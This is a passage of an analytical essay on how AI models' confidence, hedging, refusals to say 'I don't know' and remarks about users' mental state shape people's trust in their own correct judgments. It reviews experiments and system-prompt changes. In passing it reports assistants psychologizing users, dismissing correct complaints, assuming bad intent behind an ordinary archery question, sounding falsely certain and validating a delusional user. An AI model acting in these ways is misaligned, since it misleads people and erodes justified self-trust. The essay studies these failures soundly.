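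### Doubting the assistant and doubting oneself

Participants in the puzzle study judged the AI's work, so the study measured doubt about the AI's answer, not doubt about their own answers. An assistant's hedge usually gives people little reason to doubt their own answers.

Suppose a user is 80% sure of her answer to a question with two options. The assistant is right 90% of the time when it answers plainly and 55% of the time when it hedges, and its errors are independent of hers. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence in her own answer should become:

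| | Assistant agrees | Assistant disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 97% | 31% |
| Hedged answer | 83% | 77% |

If a user is right and the assistant is wrong, a hedge helps her keep most of her confidence. If the assistant agrees with her, a hedged answer still leaves her slightly more confident than she was, though an unwarranted hedge would leave her at 83% when she could have been at 97%.

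Some hedges are about the question itself. If an assistant replies that experts disagree, a user may reasonably conclude that the question is harder than she thought and trust her own answer less. People can also misread a hedge. For example, some readers may have taken ChatGPT's "unsure" verdicts on false headlines as mild support.

Studies that measure people's confidence in an AI and in themselves suggest that the two can change separately. In the first study by Colombatto and colleagues, 200 people chose whether to see an AI's suggestions for planning events. Those who asked for suggestions became more confident in the AI, while those who declined became more confident in themselves. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) examined an AI that sometimes declined to answer. Abstaining made people with low perceived expertise less willing to accept the AI's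 advice, but the study found no sign that it changed participants' confidence in their own answers.

Self-confidence matters for whether people keep a correct answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people had 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation for each extra point of confidence in their first answer. An assistant that lowered people's self-confidence might therefore make them easier to talk out of their answers later.

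### How an AI's confidence affects people's own

People seem to copy an assistant's level of confidence, even though Bayes' theorem gives them no reason to. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 American adults use details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave each prediction on a slider that also recorded their confidence, from 51% to 100%.

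Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone. The AI gave a numerical confidence with each prediction. It was right 80% of the time and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was well calibrated. Without help, participants were right 64% of the time.

During the middle stage, participants gave their own prediction and confidence on each question before they saw the AI's. The experiment therefore measured confidence in their own answers, which the AI could influence only through what it had shown them on earlier questions. Li and colleagues compared each participant's average confidence with the AI's average. The gap was smaller in the middle stage than in the first by about 0.4 standard deviations, a modest shift. Many participants who had been less confident than the AI became more confident, and some who had been more confident became less so.

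Part of the change persisted after participants stopped using the AI. In the final 40 questions, the gap was wider than in the middle stage but still narrower than at the start. However, the experiment was designed to take about 30 minutes, so these results can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

Half of the participants learned after every question whether they had answered correctly. Their confidence moved less toward the AI's, and by the last stage the gap between the two was no longer clearly different from what it had been at the start. Participants without feedback kept most of the shift. Feedback probably helped because it showed people how often they were right, which was a better guide than the AI's confidence.

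The AI advised some participants, worked with others as a partner whose answer counted if it was the more confident one, and made the decisions while the rest watched. Its role made no detectable difference, so people may pick up an AI's level of confidence just by seeing it.

When the AI was an adviser, participants could revise their prediction after seeing the AI's. Their average confidence was typically within 3 points of the AI's average for these final decisions, and within 8 points for their first answers. This makes sense if they often adopted the AI's prediction, because the AI's confidence was then a good guide to whether they were right, though it was a poor guide to how often their own first answers were right.

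The experiment had no group that answered all 120 questions without an AI. Most participants started out less confident than the AI, so some of the shift could have come from practice, which might make people more confident even without an AI. Practice is a less likely explanation for the people whose confidence fell, although an unusually high first-stage average could also have fallen by chance.

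### Who ends up worse calibrated

Moving toward an AI's confidence helps some people and harms others, depending on how often they are right. Li and colleagues distinguish four types of user, which they label A to D. The figures below are invented, and assume that everyone moves halfway toward an AI that is 80% confident:

| Type of user | Right | Confidence before | Confidence after | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
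|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: overconfident, surer than the AI | 65% | 90% | 85% | Falls from 25 to 20 points |
| B: overconfident, less sure than the AI | 65% | 70% | 75% | Grows from 5 to 10 points |
| C: underconfident, surer than the AI | 95% | 90% | 85% | Grows from 5 to 10 points |
| D: underconfident, less sure than the AI | 90% | 70% | 75% | Falls from 20 to 15 points |

Type D users can also become overconfident. If the last user in the table were right only 72% of the time, her confidence would go from slightly too low to slightly too high.

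Type C users are the ones whose justified confidence an AI could erode. They are right even more often than they think, and following the AI makes them doubt themselves further. None of the 270 participants was type C, which would have required being right more than 80% of the time on questions where the average was 64%. The harm to type C users is therefore a prediction from the model and was not observed in this experiment.

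The main problem in the middle stage was that overconfident people became more overconfident (type B, 201 participants). Another 44 participants were type D and 25 were type A. Among those who had the AI as an adviser, people with worse calibration followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected more correct advice and made less accurate final decisions. The AI's confidence seems to have made most of these users more attached to their own answers, whether right or wrong.

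Unwarranted hedging could do harm because an assistant that expressed less confidence would create more type C users. For example, an assistant might be right 70% of the time but hedge so much that it seems only 60% confident. If a user who is right 85% of the time but only 75% confident moves halfway toward the assistant's apparent confidence, she ends up about 68% confident. The gap between her confidence and her accuracy grows from 10 points to about 17.

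That drop could change what she does. Suppose she knows from experience that the assistant is right 70% of the time, and she sides with whichever of them seems more likely to be right. When they disagree, she keeps her answer if she is 75% confident in it but gives it up if she is 68% confident. If their errors are independent, her own answer would have been right in 71% of those disagreements.

The AI in the experiment showed its confidence as percentages, and nobody has yet established whether spoken or written hedges affect people's self-confidence in the same way. A reader may notice "80%" on every question but pay little attention to "I think".

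### Models usually sound too sure

People who use language models are more likely to encounter false certainty than needless doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave exam questions to nine models available in 2023. Without special instructions, only about 5% of answers contained any phrase expressing certainty or doubt. When the researchers asked for such phrases, most models used confident ones more often than hedges, and 47% of the confident answers were wrong. Hedged answers were wrong 68% of the time, so the hedges were somewhat informative.

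Training may be one reason assistants avoid hedging. Developers have people choose between pairs of answers, train a program called a reward model to predict those choices, and then use its scores to train the assistant. Zhou and colleagues tested an openly available reward model, which gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, emphatic answers 0.82 and hedged answers −1.86. In the data used to train it, people had also chosen hedged answers somewhat less often. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to avoid hedging, even when hedging was warranted.

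Newer models still seldom hedge in the puzzle game. Poelitz and colleagues found hedges in fewer than 1% of turns with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The models sometimes produced a question instead, but even GPT-5, which produced the most, did so on only 17% of turns when it received the pieces as images.

When models do hedge, their wording is hard to interpret. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated a model's underlying confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and checking how often its answers contradicted each other. If a model used "perhaps" in an unusual but consistent way, readers could still learn what it meant.

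The models did not use hedges very consistently. Different hedges tended to go with similar levels of confidence, and the confidence behind a given hedge varied with the type of task. Someone who learned what GPT-5's hedges meant on one set of questions and used them to estimate its confidence would be off by 11 percentage points on average on new questions from that set, and by 26 points on a different set. For most models, much of the apparent pattern came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences, so the presence of a hedge may be more informative than its exact wording.

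Models can struggle to express probabilities in words even when they are given the numbers. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions about matters such as floods and cancer, and had them pick from fixed lists of phrases like "very likely" and "somewhat uncertain". The models usually picked the same phrase when given the same prediction again, but stronger phrases did not reliably go with higher numbers. They were worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was than how likely the event was, and giving them the key statistics directly did not solve the problem.

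Readers may sense that a confident tone is unreliable but not know what to do about it. In an interview study of people using AI for health information, *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), one participant said, "It sounds so sure, but I don't know if it's right." Four older participants often lost confidence when a response used medical terms they didn't know. An answer can apparently make people doubt their own understanding even if it doesn't hedge or contradict them.

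### Learning what an assistant's confidence is worth

Accurate hedges can help people a great deal. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a game in which an AI named Marvin gave the capitals of little-known countries, and participants chose whether to rely on its answer or look it up later. When they saw only the opening words of a reply, they relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, roughly as often as on emphatic ones, and on hedged replies about 10% of the time. So people treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one.

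Three further groups of 25 people played 50 rounds with feedback. For one group, Marvin hedged only when it was wrong, and participants made the right choice 97% of the time. For another, Marvin hedged five correct answers in the first 20 rounds. Participants made the right choice 66% of the time in those rounds and 98% of the time afterward, so the unwarranted hedges did no detectable lasting harm. For the third group, Marvin was emphatic about five wrong answers. These participants did better in the early rounds (76%) but reached only 86% once Marvin's wording became accurate.

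False confidence therefore had the longer-lasting effect in this game. The early harm from unwarranted hedging was also less serious than it looks from the 66% figure, because participants who didn't rely on a correct answer only had to look it up. They were unlikely to know the capitals themselves, so they had few correct answers of their own to give up, and the game measured their doubt about the AI's answers.

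Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, show more directly that people can adjust to an underconfident AI. They had 200 people judge whether an AI was right about which color of dot was most common in a brief animation. Each color had the same number of dots, so participants could rely only on the AI's stated confidence and the feedback they got after each judgment. The underconfident AI typically gave about 50% confidence when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. Participants' judgments of it were correct 62% of the time in the first ten trials and 88% in the last ten. With an overconfident AI, they improved from 55% to 87%.

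This experiment also measured doubt about the AI's answer, and the result helps explain what went wrong in the puzzle study. When an assistant always sounds less sure than it should, but sounds surer when it is right, people who get feedback can learn to trust its answers somewhat more than its wording suggests. If it hedges on right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, they can learn only to ignore the hedges.

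### When people reject a confident AI

People don't always accept a confident AI's judgment. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations were true. Each account came with a verdict that participants believed was from an AI lie detector. Both the verdicts and the participants' answers used a scale from −50 (very confident that the account was a lie) to +50 (very confident that it was true). The researchers had made up the verdicts, which were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other, and had told each group its figure.

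When the AI called an account a lie, participants' ratings were on average 19 points closer to "true" than its verdict. When it called an account true, ratings were only 5 points closer to "lie". The more confident an accusation was, the further participants moved away from it.

Some of that pattern is arithmetic. A person who halved every verdict would move 5 points away from −10 and 20 points from −40, without being more suspicious of confident verdicts. But halving wouldn't explain why participants resisted accusations more than verdicts of truth, or why their judgments were worse than the AI's. With the better detector, the AI's ratings would put a randomly chosen true account above a randomly chosen lie 90% of the time, compared with 76% for participants' ratings. If participants had only halved the AI's verdicts, their figure would also have been 90%.

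The researchers assigned the AI's confidence at random, so a confident accusation was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one. Participants lost nothing by giving that confidence little weight, but they were wrong to overrule so many verdicts from a detector that was right 89% of the time.

Loconte and colleagues suggest that people normally assume others are honest and are reluctant to accuse anyone of lying. Participants who thought they could outperform the AI also departed further from its verdicts. Participants saw each verdict before judging for themselves, so the study measured doubt about the AI's answer and can't show whether anyone abandoned a correct judgment of their own. Earlier research found that people without special methods detect lies at about chance level, so these participants were probably already overconfident in their own judgment.

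## Remarks about the user's state of mind

Psychologizing means responding to a claim by describing the mental or emotional state of the person who made it, without addressing the claim. For example, an assistant might tell a user who has pointed out a mistake that she sounds stressed. This casts doubt on the user, whereas a hedge expresses doubt about the assistant's own answer. Even without saying that she is wrong, the assistant may lead her to wonder whether she is thinking clearly.

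OpenAI and Anthropic have both had complaints about remarks of this kind, and both have since changed how their assistants talk to people.

### "Stop. Take a breath."

In March 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model from GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant. In the announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI conceded that the old model could seem "cringe" and make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It promised fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

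OpenAI also published both models' replies to some ordinary questions. When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." The user hadn't suggested being broken. Denying something nobody has asserted raises it as a possibility, much as a leading question can. Later, after listing some mistakes the user might be making, GPT-5.2 added that none of them meant the user was unlovable.

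GPT-5.3's response still contains much of the reassurance, although OpenAI says the model goes straight to the answer without it. The first sentence says that people who struggle with dating in the city don't usually have something wrong with them, and a later heading says that the user might not be the problem. The main difference is that the opening is now about people in general, so it gives the user less reason to think that the assistant has noticed something about them.

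In another pair of replies, GPT-5.2 made an assumption about the user's intent. The user asked for help with trajectory calculations for a very long archery shot, and GPT-5.2 began by explaining that it wouldn't help anyone hit a real target at long range. GPT-5.3 just asked about the bow, the arrow and the distance.

Neither user had stated a belief that could be right or wrong, so these examples show what the remarks were like but not whether they led anyone to give up a correct judgment.

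### The long-conversation reminder

Anthropic's case has more to do with beliefs, because the company told its assistant, Claude, to look for signs that users had lost touch with reality. By September 2025, users had discovered that Anthropic was adding a block of text, the "long conversation reminder", to their messages once a conversation had gone on for a while. It didn't appear in the chat itself, but Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, explains that people could read it in the log of Claude's reasoning. In the passages he quotes, Anthropic instructed Claude:

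- not to start a reply by calling an idea good, fascinating or profound
- to evaluate theories and claims critically instead of automatically agreeing with them
- to avoid reinforcing the beliefs of anyone who "may unknowingly be experiencing" symptoms such as mania, psychosis or "loss of attachment with reality"

These quotations come from a critic, but Anthropic's own documents support them. *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) contains dated versions of the instructions that this model receives at the start of a chat. In the version from 15 October 2025, Anthropic confirms that it adds reminders to the end of users' messages. It also includes the passage about mania and psychosis almost word for word, and asks Claude to watch for "escalating detachment from reality" even when a conversation starts harmlessly.

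On 19 November 2025, Anthropic removed the line about escalating detachment and added that reasonable disagreements between a user and Claude "should not be considered detachment from reality". Anthropic doesn't give a reason for the change, but it probably added the sentence because someone thought Claude might confuse disagreement with detachment.

A bigger change came in 2026. The April instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), had no general rule against commenting on a user's state of mind. By 1 September, the instructions for Claude Fable 5.1 had one. According to *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Claude should avoid making claims about anyone's mental state, shouldn't psychoanalyze people unless they ask, and shouldn't name a diagnosis the user hasn't mentioned. The November instructions for Haiku 4.5 contain the same rules.

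Anthropic still uses the reminder, which it now describes as a way to help Claude remember its instructions, and still wants Claude to share its concerns openly if it notices signs of mania or psychosis. Claude therefore has to generally avoid claims about a user's mental state but raise the subject when the signs are strong enough, a threshold the instructions don't define. The instructions may also differ between chats, as Anthropic's *System prompts* states that, for current models, the published version applies only to some chats with web search turned off.

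Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders* gives a first-person account of being treated as unwell. At three in the morning one day in September 2025, a woman was talking to her AI companion, a character Claude was playing. Claude dropped the character, treated the companion as a possible delusion, and suggested professional help. She came back about six hours later and argued her case, and Claude apologized.

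This is a weak source. The woman wrote it together with the companion, and it doesn't show whether the reminder caused Claude's reply. It also isn't a clear example of a correct judgment, since readers will disagree about whether her view of the companion was sound. Claude's apology doesn't show that she was right, because an assistant may give in to a persistent user even when the user is wrong.

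### Why the companies took the risk

Both companies were responding to a real danger. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) describes delusions that often come to include the chatbot itself. Some of those affected had a history of psychosis or mood disorders, but others had no psychiatric history. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) reports 700 million weekly users in July 2025, which would mean about 490,000 people a week.

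OpenAI also faced legal pressure. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes complaints about delusions to the US Federal Trade Commission and a lawsuit in August 2025 over the suicide of a 16-year-old, after which OpenAI added safeguards. More lawsuits against the company followed in November, a month before it released GPT-5.2. OpenAI hasn't said why that model talks to users the way it does, but training it to calm people in distress is a plausible explanation.

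An assistant is right to prompt doubt in some users. McGill University describes a test in which researchers posed as a user with delusions and told Google's Gemini that they were going to the tallest building to share their message with the world. Gemini wished them "profound clarity". A real person in that state would have been much better off with an assistant that questioned their thinking.

Anthropic acknowledges in a post on protecting users' wellbeing that this is hard to get right for everyone. In one test, newer models continued real conversations in which older versions of Claude may have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately 37% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 10% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic attributes Haiku's result to training that emphasized pushback. It found that this "can sometimes feel excessive to the user" and reduced the tendency in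 Opus 4.5. The percentages count only appropriate corrections, so they don't show how often a model pushed back against someone who was right.

### Evidence about one's own thinking

Philosophers use the term "higher-order evidence" for evidence about whether one is thinking well. The woman with too little oxygen in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example has evidence of this kind. David Christensen gives another example in his paper *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). A medical resident diagnoses a patient and prescribes treatment, and a nurse then points out that the resident has been awake for 36 hours. The resident knows that tired doctors make mistakes, so he should become less confident in the diagnosis until he has rechecked it.

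But he has learned nothing new about the patient, and the symptoms and test results support the diagnosis as well as they did before. A well-rested colleague who had reached the same diagnosis independently would have no reason to doubt it on hearing how long the resident had been awake. In Christensen's view, the resident has to set aside his reasons for the diagnosis to some extent, even if they are excellent, because his ability to judge them is in question.

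An assistant's remark about a user's state of mind could make her less confident in a claim without giving her any argument to rebut.

Doubt of this kind can also spread. Suppose a user answering questions with two options is right 90% of the time when she is thinking clearly and 50% of the time when she isn't. If she is 98% sure that she is thinking clearly, she should be about 89% confident in each answer:

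0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 50% ≈ 89%

If a remark makes her only 70% sure that she is thinking clearly, her confidence should drop to 78%. That doubt applies to every answer she has given that evening, whereas an ordinary contradiction mostly affects the answer being contradicted.

Going over her reasoning again may not help the user much, because whatever is clouding her judgment could also affect the second look. She would do better with a check that doesn't depend on her state of mind, such as a calculator, a written record or a friend.

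### How much a remark should count

The nurse's comment is good evidence because she knows how long the resident has been awake. An assistant usually has only the user's messages to go on. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude had been telling users to go to bed, sometimes repeatedly, and often got the time wrong. One user said Claude often told them this at around 8:30 in the morning. If an assistant is as likely to send a rested person to bed as a tired one, its advice is not evidence that the user is tired.

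Even an assistant that is good at spotting mental illness will mostly warn people who are well, because few users are unwell. Suppose that 0.07% of users are unwell, and that the assistant expresses concern to 90% of them and to 1% of everyone else. Out of a million users, it would correctly warn 630 and wrongly warn 9,993, so a user who gets a warning would have about a 6% chance of being unwell. If she is as accurate as the user in the last example, her confidence in an answer should fall only from 90% to 88%.

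That result depends heavily on how common the problem is. OpenAI could count only people whose messages showed signs of illness, so the true share may be higher. If it were ten times as high, a warned user would have a 39% chance of being unwell, and her confidence should fall to 74%. The model is also too simple, because a person with a delusion about her neighbors may still be good at arithmetic.

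In the first case, the warnings might still be worth giving. They could lead some of the 630 to get help, and the others would lose little if they treated the warning as the weak evidence it is. But people might treat it like a doctor's opinion and lose much more confidence than they should.

People in a manic state often feel unusually clear-headed, so a user can believe she is fine and be wrong. This gives an assistant good reason not to accept every denial that something is wrong. But if it treats a denial as a symptom, nothing she says can count as evidence that she is well.

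*MHSafeEval* (2026), a set of tests for AI counselors, treats this as a form of harm. Its scale for "pathologizing" includes taking a client's disagreement as further evidence that something is wrong with her. At the most severe level, the counselor makes a client's awareness of danger in an abusive situation seem like part of her illness, so she may stay in danger. Anthropic's sentence about reasonable disagreements guards against the same mistake.

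### Two replies to a correct complaint

Suppose an assistant has drawn up a household budget. The user correctly complains that it left out the rent for March, which makes the total $1,200 too low, and that this is the second time she has had to mention it.

The assistant could address the claim: "You're right, the March rent is missing. The total should be $15,400, not $14,200."

The AI could instead address the person: "I can hear how stressful this is. Take a breath. Money worries can make small things feel much bigger."

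The remark about stress may well be true, since she had to report the same error twice. But it leaves the wrong total in the budget and treats her report of a mistake as a sign of how she feels. It also gives a reason she might believe the rent was missing even if it wasn't, much as ChatGPT explained away reports of Maduro's capture.

She can look at the row for March and see that she is right, so the remark will probably irritate her more than it unsettles her. It could do more damage if she had complained that a colleague keeps taking credit for her work, because she couldn't check that in a spreadsheet and the assistant might be the only one she had told.

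An assistant with good grounds for concern can both correct a mistake and express the concern. If the user had mentioned that she hadn't slept for four days, the assistant could have corrected the total first and then said it was worried about her. That order would have made it clear that the worry wasn't a way of dismissing her complaint.

Ni and Yang suggest a similar separation for chatbots that have to break off an emotional conversation for safety reasons. They think an abrupt refusal can leave people feeling rejected or ashamed, so they would have the chatbot explain, "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." In another of their examples, the chatbot invites a distressed user to "slow down for a moment", which is similar to the phrases OpenAI decided to cut back on. The same words may help someone in a crisis but annoy someone who has asked an ordinary question.

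### The comparison with gaslighting

The blogger who argued with ChatGPT about Maduro called it a gaslighting chatbot. The term "gaslighting" comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, in which a husband tries to convince his wife that she is losing her mind. The philosopher Kate Abramson gives one of the best-known accounts of gaslighting in *Turning Up the Lights on Gaslighting* (2014) and a later book. In her view, a gaslighter can't tolerate someone's disagreement, so he tries to make her see her own perceptions, memories and reactions as groundless or even crazy, not merely mistaken. Once she no longer trusts her own judgment, she can't challenge him.

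Psychologizing moves the conversation from what the user said to whether she is fit to say it. If the assistant then treats her objections as symptoms, she can't easily disagree.

The comparison with gaslighting fails because the intent is different. Abramson allows that gaslighters may not be conscious of what they are doing, so the lack of a deliberate plan doesn't rule out gaslighting. But she thinks they have a motive, which is to be free of the other person's disagreement. Anthropic wrote its instructions to stop Claude from agreeing with delusions, and later told Claude to treat reasonable disagreement as normal. Nothing suggests that either company wanted users to stop trusting themselves.

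Gaslighting also usually goes on for months or years, and the victim often depends on the person doing it, whereas a user can close the chat, start a new one and perhaps get a different answer. Assistants also often back down, as Claude did the next morning, although ChatGPT kept arguing with the blogger. The comparison is closest for people who talk to one assistant every day and have few others to ask.

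Some philosophers use "gaslighting" more broadly. Rachel McKinnon (now Veronica Ivy) argues in *Allies Behaving Badly* (2017) that well-meaning people can gaslight someone without intending to. In one of her examples, a trans woman reports harassment, and a supportive colleague suggests that she must have misperceived it because she is emotional. By that standard, an assistant's remark about a user's state of mind could count as gaslighting.

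Intent matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame and how to respond. A company that never meant to undermine its users can rewrite an instruction, while a gaslighter has a reason to continue. Intent matters less for predicting how a remark will affect a user's confidence, because that depends on what she concludes from it.

### Complaints are not measurements

None of this evidence comes from a controlled study of users' confidence. OpenAI acted on feedback about tone. Anthropic's tests and *MHSafeEval* grade what models write, not what people believe afterward. Ni and Yang present their account as a framework for others to test. The philosophical argument explains how a remark could lower someone's confidence in a correct claim, but not how often that happens or how large the effect is. To measure this, researchers would need to add such remarks at random to otherwise identical replies.

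Fitzgerald asserts that users who saw the reminder began "doubting their own perceptions and thinking", but he gives no data. The reactions he describes in most detail are anger, a sense of betrayal and a loss of trust, all directed at Claude. A user who finds an assistant patronizing may believe it less without losing confidence in her own judgment.

Complaints are a poor guide to lost confidence because people who complain usually still think they were right. The woman with the AI companion was sure enough of herself to go back and argue. A user who accepted that she had been confused would see no reason to complain. The number of complaints could therefore be much higher or lower than the number of people who lost confidence in a correct belief.

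## Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A person who doesn't know the answer to a question can still correctly judge that she doesn't know, and she can lose that judgment. Suppose a stranger at a station asks a woman which platform the next train leaves from, and she is only 30% sure that it is platform 4. If she says "platform 4", he will probably miss his train, whereas if she says "I don't know", he will look at the departure board. "I don't know" is the right answer because it is true and her best guess is too unreliable to be worth passing on.

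Someone who is asked which platform a train leaves from, and doesn't know, would be correct to say "I don't know." If she checks her phone and an assistant wrongly tells her platform 7, she may repeat that instead, although nobody argued with her.

### How sure is sure enough

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, describe the decision in two steps. A person estimates how likely her best answer is to be right, and she gives the answer if that estimate is above a threshold. The threshold should depend on the stakes. If a right answer gains her *G*, a wrong one costs her *L*, and silence is worth nothing, then answering pays on average when her probability of being right is greater than

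*L* / (*G* + *L*)

When the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the confidence threshold for answering instead of saying "I don't know" is 50%. When the penalty is ten times the reward, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students a 60-question general-knowledge test twice. The first time, the students had to answer every question and rate their confidence. The second time, they could skip questions, and they earned money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones. Students who lost as much for a wrong answer as they gained for a right one behaved as if they needed to be about 61% confident to answer. Those who lost ten times as much as they gained behaved as if they needed to be about 84% confident.

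Being able to skip questions made the students' answers much more reliable. Students who had to come up with the answers themselves got 47% right when they couldn't skip. When they could, 76% of the answers they gave were right with equal stakes and 88% with the heavy penalty.

But skipping only helps people who can tell which answers they should doubt. In a second experiment, some of the questions had a tempting wrong answer, such as the capital of Australia, which many people think is Sydney. The students' confidence was then a very poor guide to whether they were right, but they still used it to decide what to skip. A fluent wrong answer from an assistant might make an ordinary question misleading in the same way.

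### Film questions and an AI that was nearly always wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also get an answer from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the model got them wrong almost every time.

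In Study 1a, participants queried the model live, and it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. In the later studies, they saw one of three answers that the model had given earlier, chosen at random. The results were:

| Study | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
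| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (advice shown unasked), unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (advice shown unasked), paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* combines results from two of these studies when it reports that "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3% while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The first result is from Study 1b and the second is from Study 2, where "I don't know" was much less common even without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for confidence ratings in Study 2 encouraged people to guess. The share of "I don't know" answers was low in every study with AI, but without AI it evidently depends a lot on how researchers run the experiment,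 so no single figure for the drop means very much.

The researchers also counted blank responses and random typing as "I don't know". Some of those participants may not have bothered to answer, and having something to copy would have made that less common too.

### How many correct answers were lost

For every 100 questions, unpaid participants in Study 2 who worked without AI got 28 right and 55 wrong, and declined to answer 17. Those with AI got 10 right and 89 wrong, and declined 1. If the two groups were otherwise alike, as random assignment should ensure, the AI not only led people to answer questions they would have declined, but also led them to miss at least 18 of the 28 they would have got right, or nearly two thirds.

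Some of the 10 correct answers may also have come from the AI. One of the AI's three stock answers about the turtle in the animated film *Momo* was that it is green, which is correct according to the researchers' answer key. Someone who copied every answer would have got about 6% right from the turtle question alone, and more if "white uniforms with dark blue trim" counted as correct for the football team. Unpaid participants in Study 4 got 7% right, which suggests that most of them copied nearly everything.

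These figures don't show which participants lost a correct answer. Marcoccia and colleagues did not ask for an answer before the advice, so their data can't distinguish participants who remembered the uniform but followed the advice from those who never tried to remember it. The data also can't identify who would have said "I don't know". The two-thirds figure is a minimum for answers that people would have got right unaided, and many of those people may never have formed the answers.

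### Having access to an answer and reading it

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that "merely having access" to AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to say "I don't know", but their participants also saw the AI's answers. In Study 2, unpaid participants asked for the AI's answer on an average of 5.4 of the six questions, so they had nearly always read one before deciding whether to give their own. In Study 4, the answer appeared without participants asking, and the results were much the same. Apparently it matters little whether people ask for the answer, as long as they see it.

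Internet access alone may have the opposite effect. In the University of Waterloo study *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know*, about 100 people said whether they knew the answers to general-knowledge questions. They were about 5% more likely to say they didn't know when they had access to the Internet. Each time they said so, they then had to look up the answer.

The two results are compatible. Asking an assistant can be a way of admitting that one doesn't know, and people may admit this readily when help is available. The problem starts if they forget, after reading a reply, that they didn't know. But participants in Study 2 asked about far more questions than the 17% that people without AI declined to answer, so they must also have asked about many they would otherwise have answered themselves.

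### What payment changed

In the paid groups, participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The researchers expected these incentives to make people say "I don't know" more often, but to have a smaller effect when people had AI.

In Study 2, which stated the rule only once, payment had no clear effect on how often people declined to answer. In Study 3, which repeated the rule on every question, payment raised "I don't know" answers by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. So the AI didn't cancel the effect of payment, as the researchers had predicted, but payment didn't come close to undoing the effect of the AI either.

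Payment did more for accuracy, which rose by 5 to 7 percentage points among people with AI. In Study 3, those who were paid asked for advice on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3. In Study 4, they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, so they must have rejected it more often. Some people with AI evidently had knowledge that they didn't use unless they were paid. They could also have looked up answers elsewhere, which the researchers didn't record. But people without AI could have done the same, and payment made no difference to their accuracy in Studies 3 and 4.

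Even paid participants would have done better to write "I don't know" for every question, which would have cost them nothing. At the rates in Study 2, someone without AI would lose an average of about 7 cents over the six questions, and someone with AI about 38 cents.

### Confidence in the AI's answer

Only Study 2 measured confidence. Unpaid participants without AI were 29.6% confident in their answers on average, and those with AI were 75.9% confident. Some of the gap may come from people who wrote "I don't know" and then rated their confidence near zero. Even if everyone who wrote "I don't know" gave a rating that low, the other answers in the group without AI would average only about 36%.

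These ratings measured participants' confidence in "your answer", which with AI was usually the model's answer, so they don't show that the AI made people surer of themselves. Suppose a participant is 40% sure, correctly, that the uniform was red and white. She then reads that it was blue, writes "blue" and gives a confidence of 76%. The data include her high confidence in the wrong answer but not her earlier belief. To detect that she had abandoned a correct belief, a researcher would need to ask for her answer and her confidence before she saw the advice.

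Comparing confidence with accuracy shows that people were overconfident when they used AI. Without it, they were about 30% confident and got 28% right, compared with 76% confident and 10% right with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people stopped saying "I don't know" because seeing a fluent answer lowers their threshold for giving one. But the ratings are also consistent with people keeping the same threshold and becoming surer that they were right. Someone who is 76% sure would answer even with a threshold of 61%, like that of Koriat and Goldsmith's students. If so, reminding people of the consequences of mistakes won't help much, and telling them how often the assistant is wrong on such questions would help more. Payment had only a small effect on how often people said "I don't know", which fits this explanation, although 10 cents may have been too little to care about.

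### Cognitive surrender

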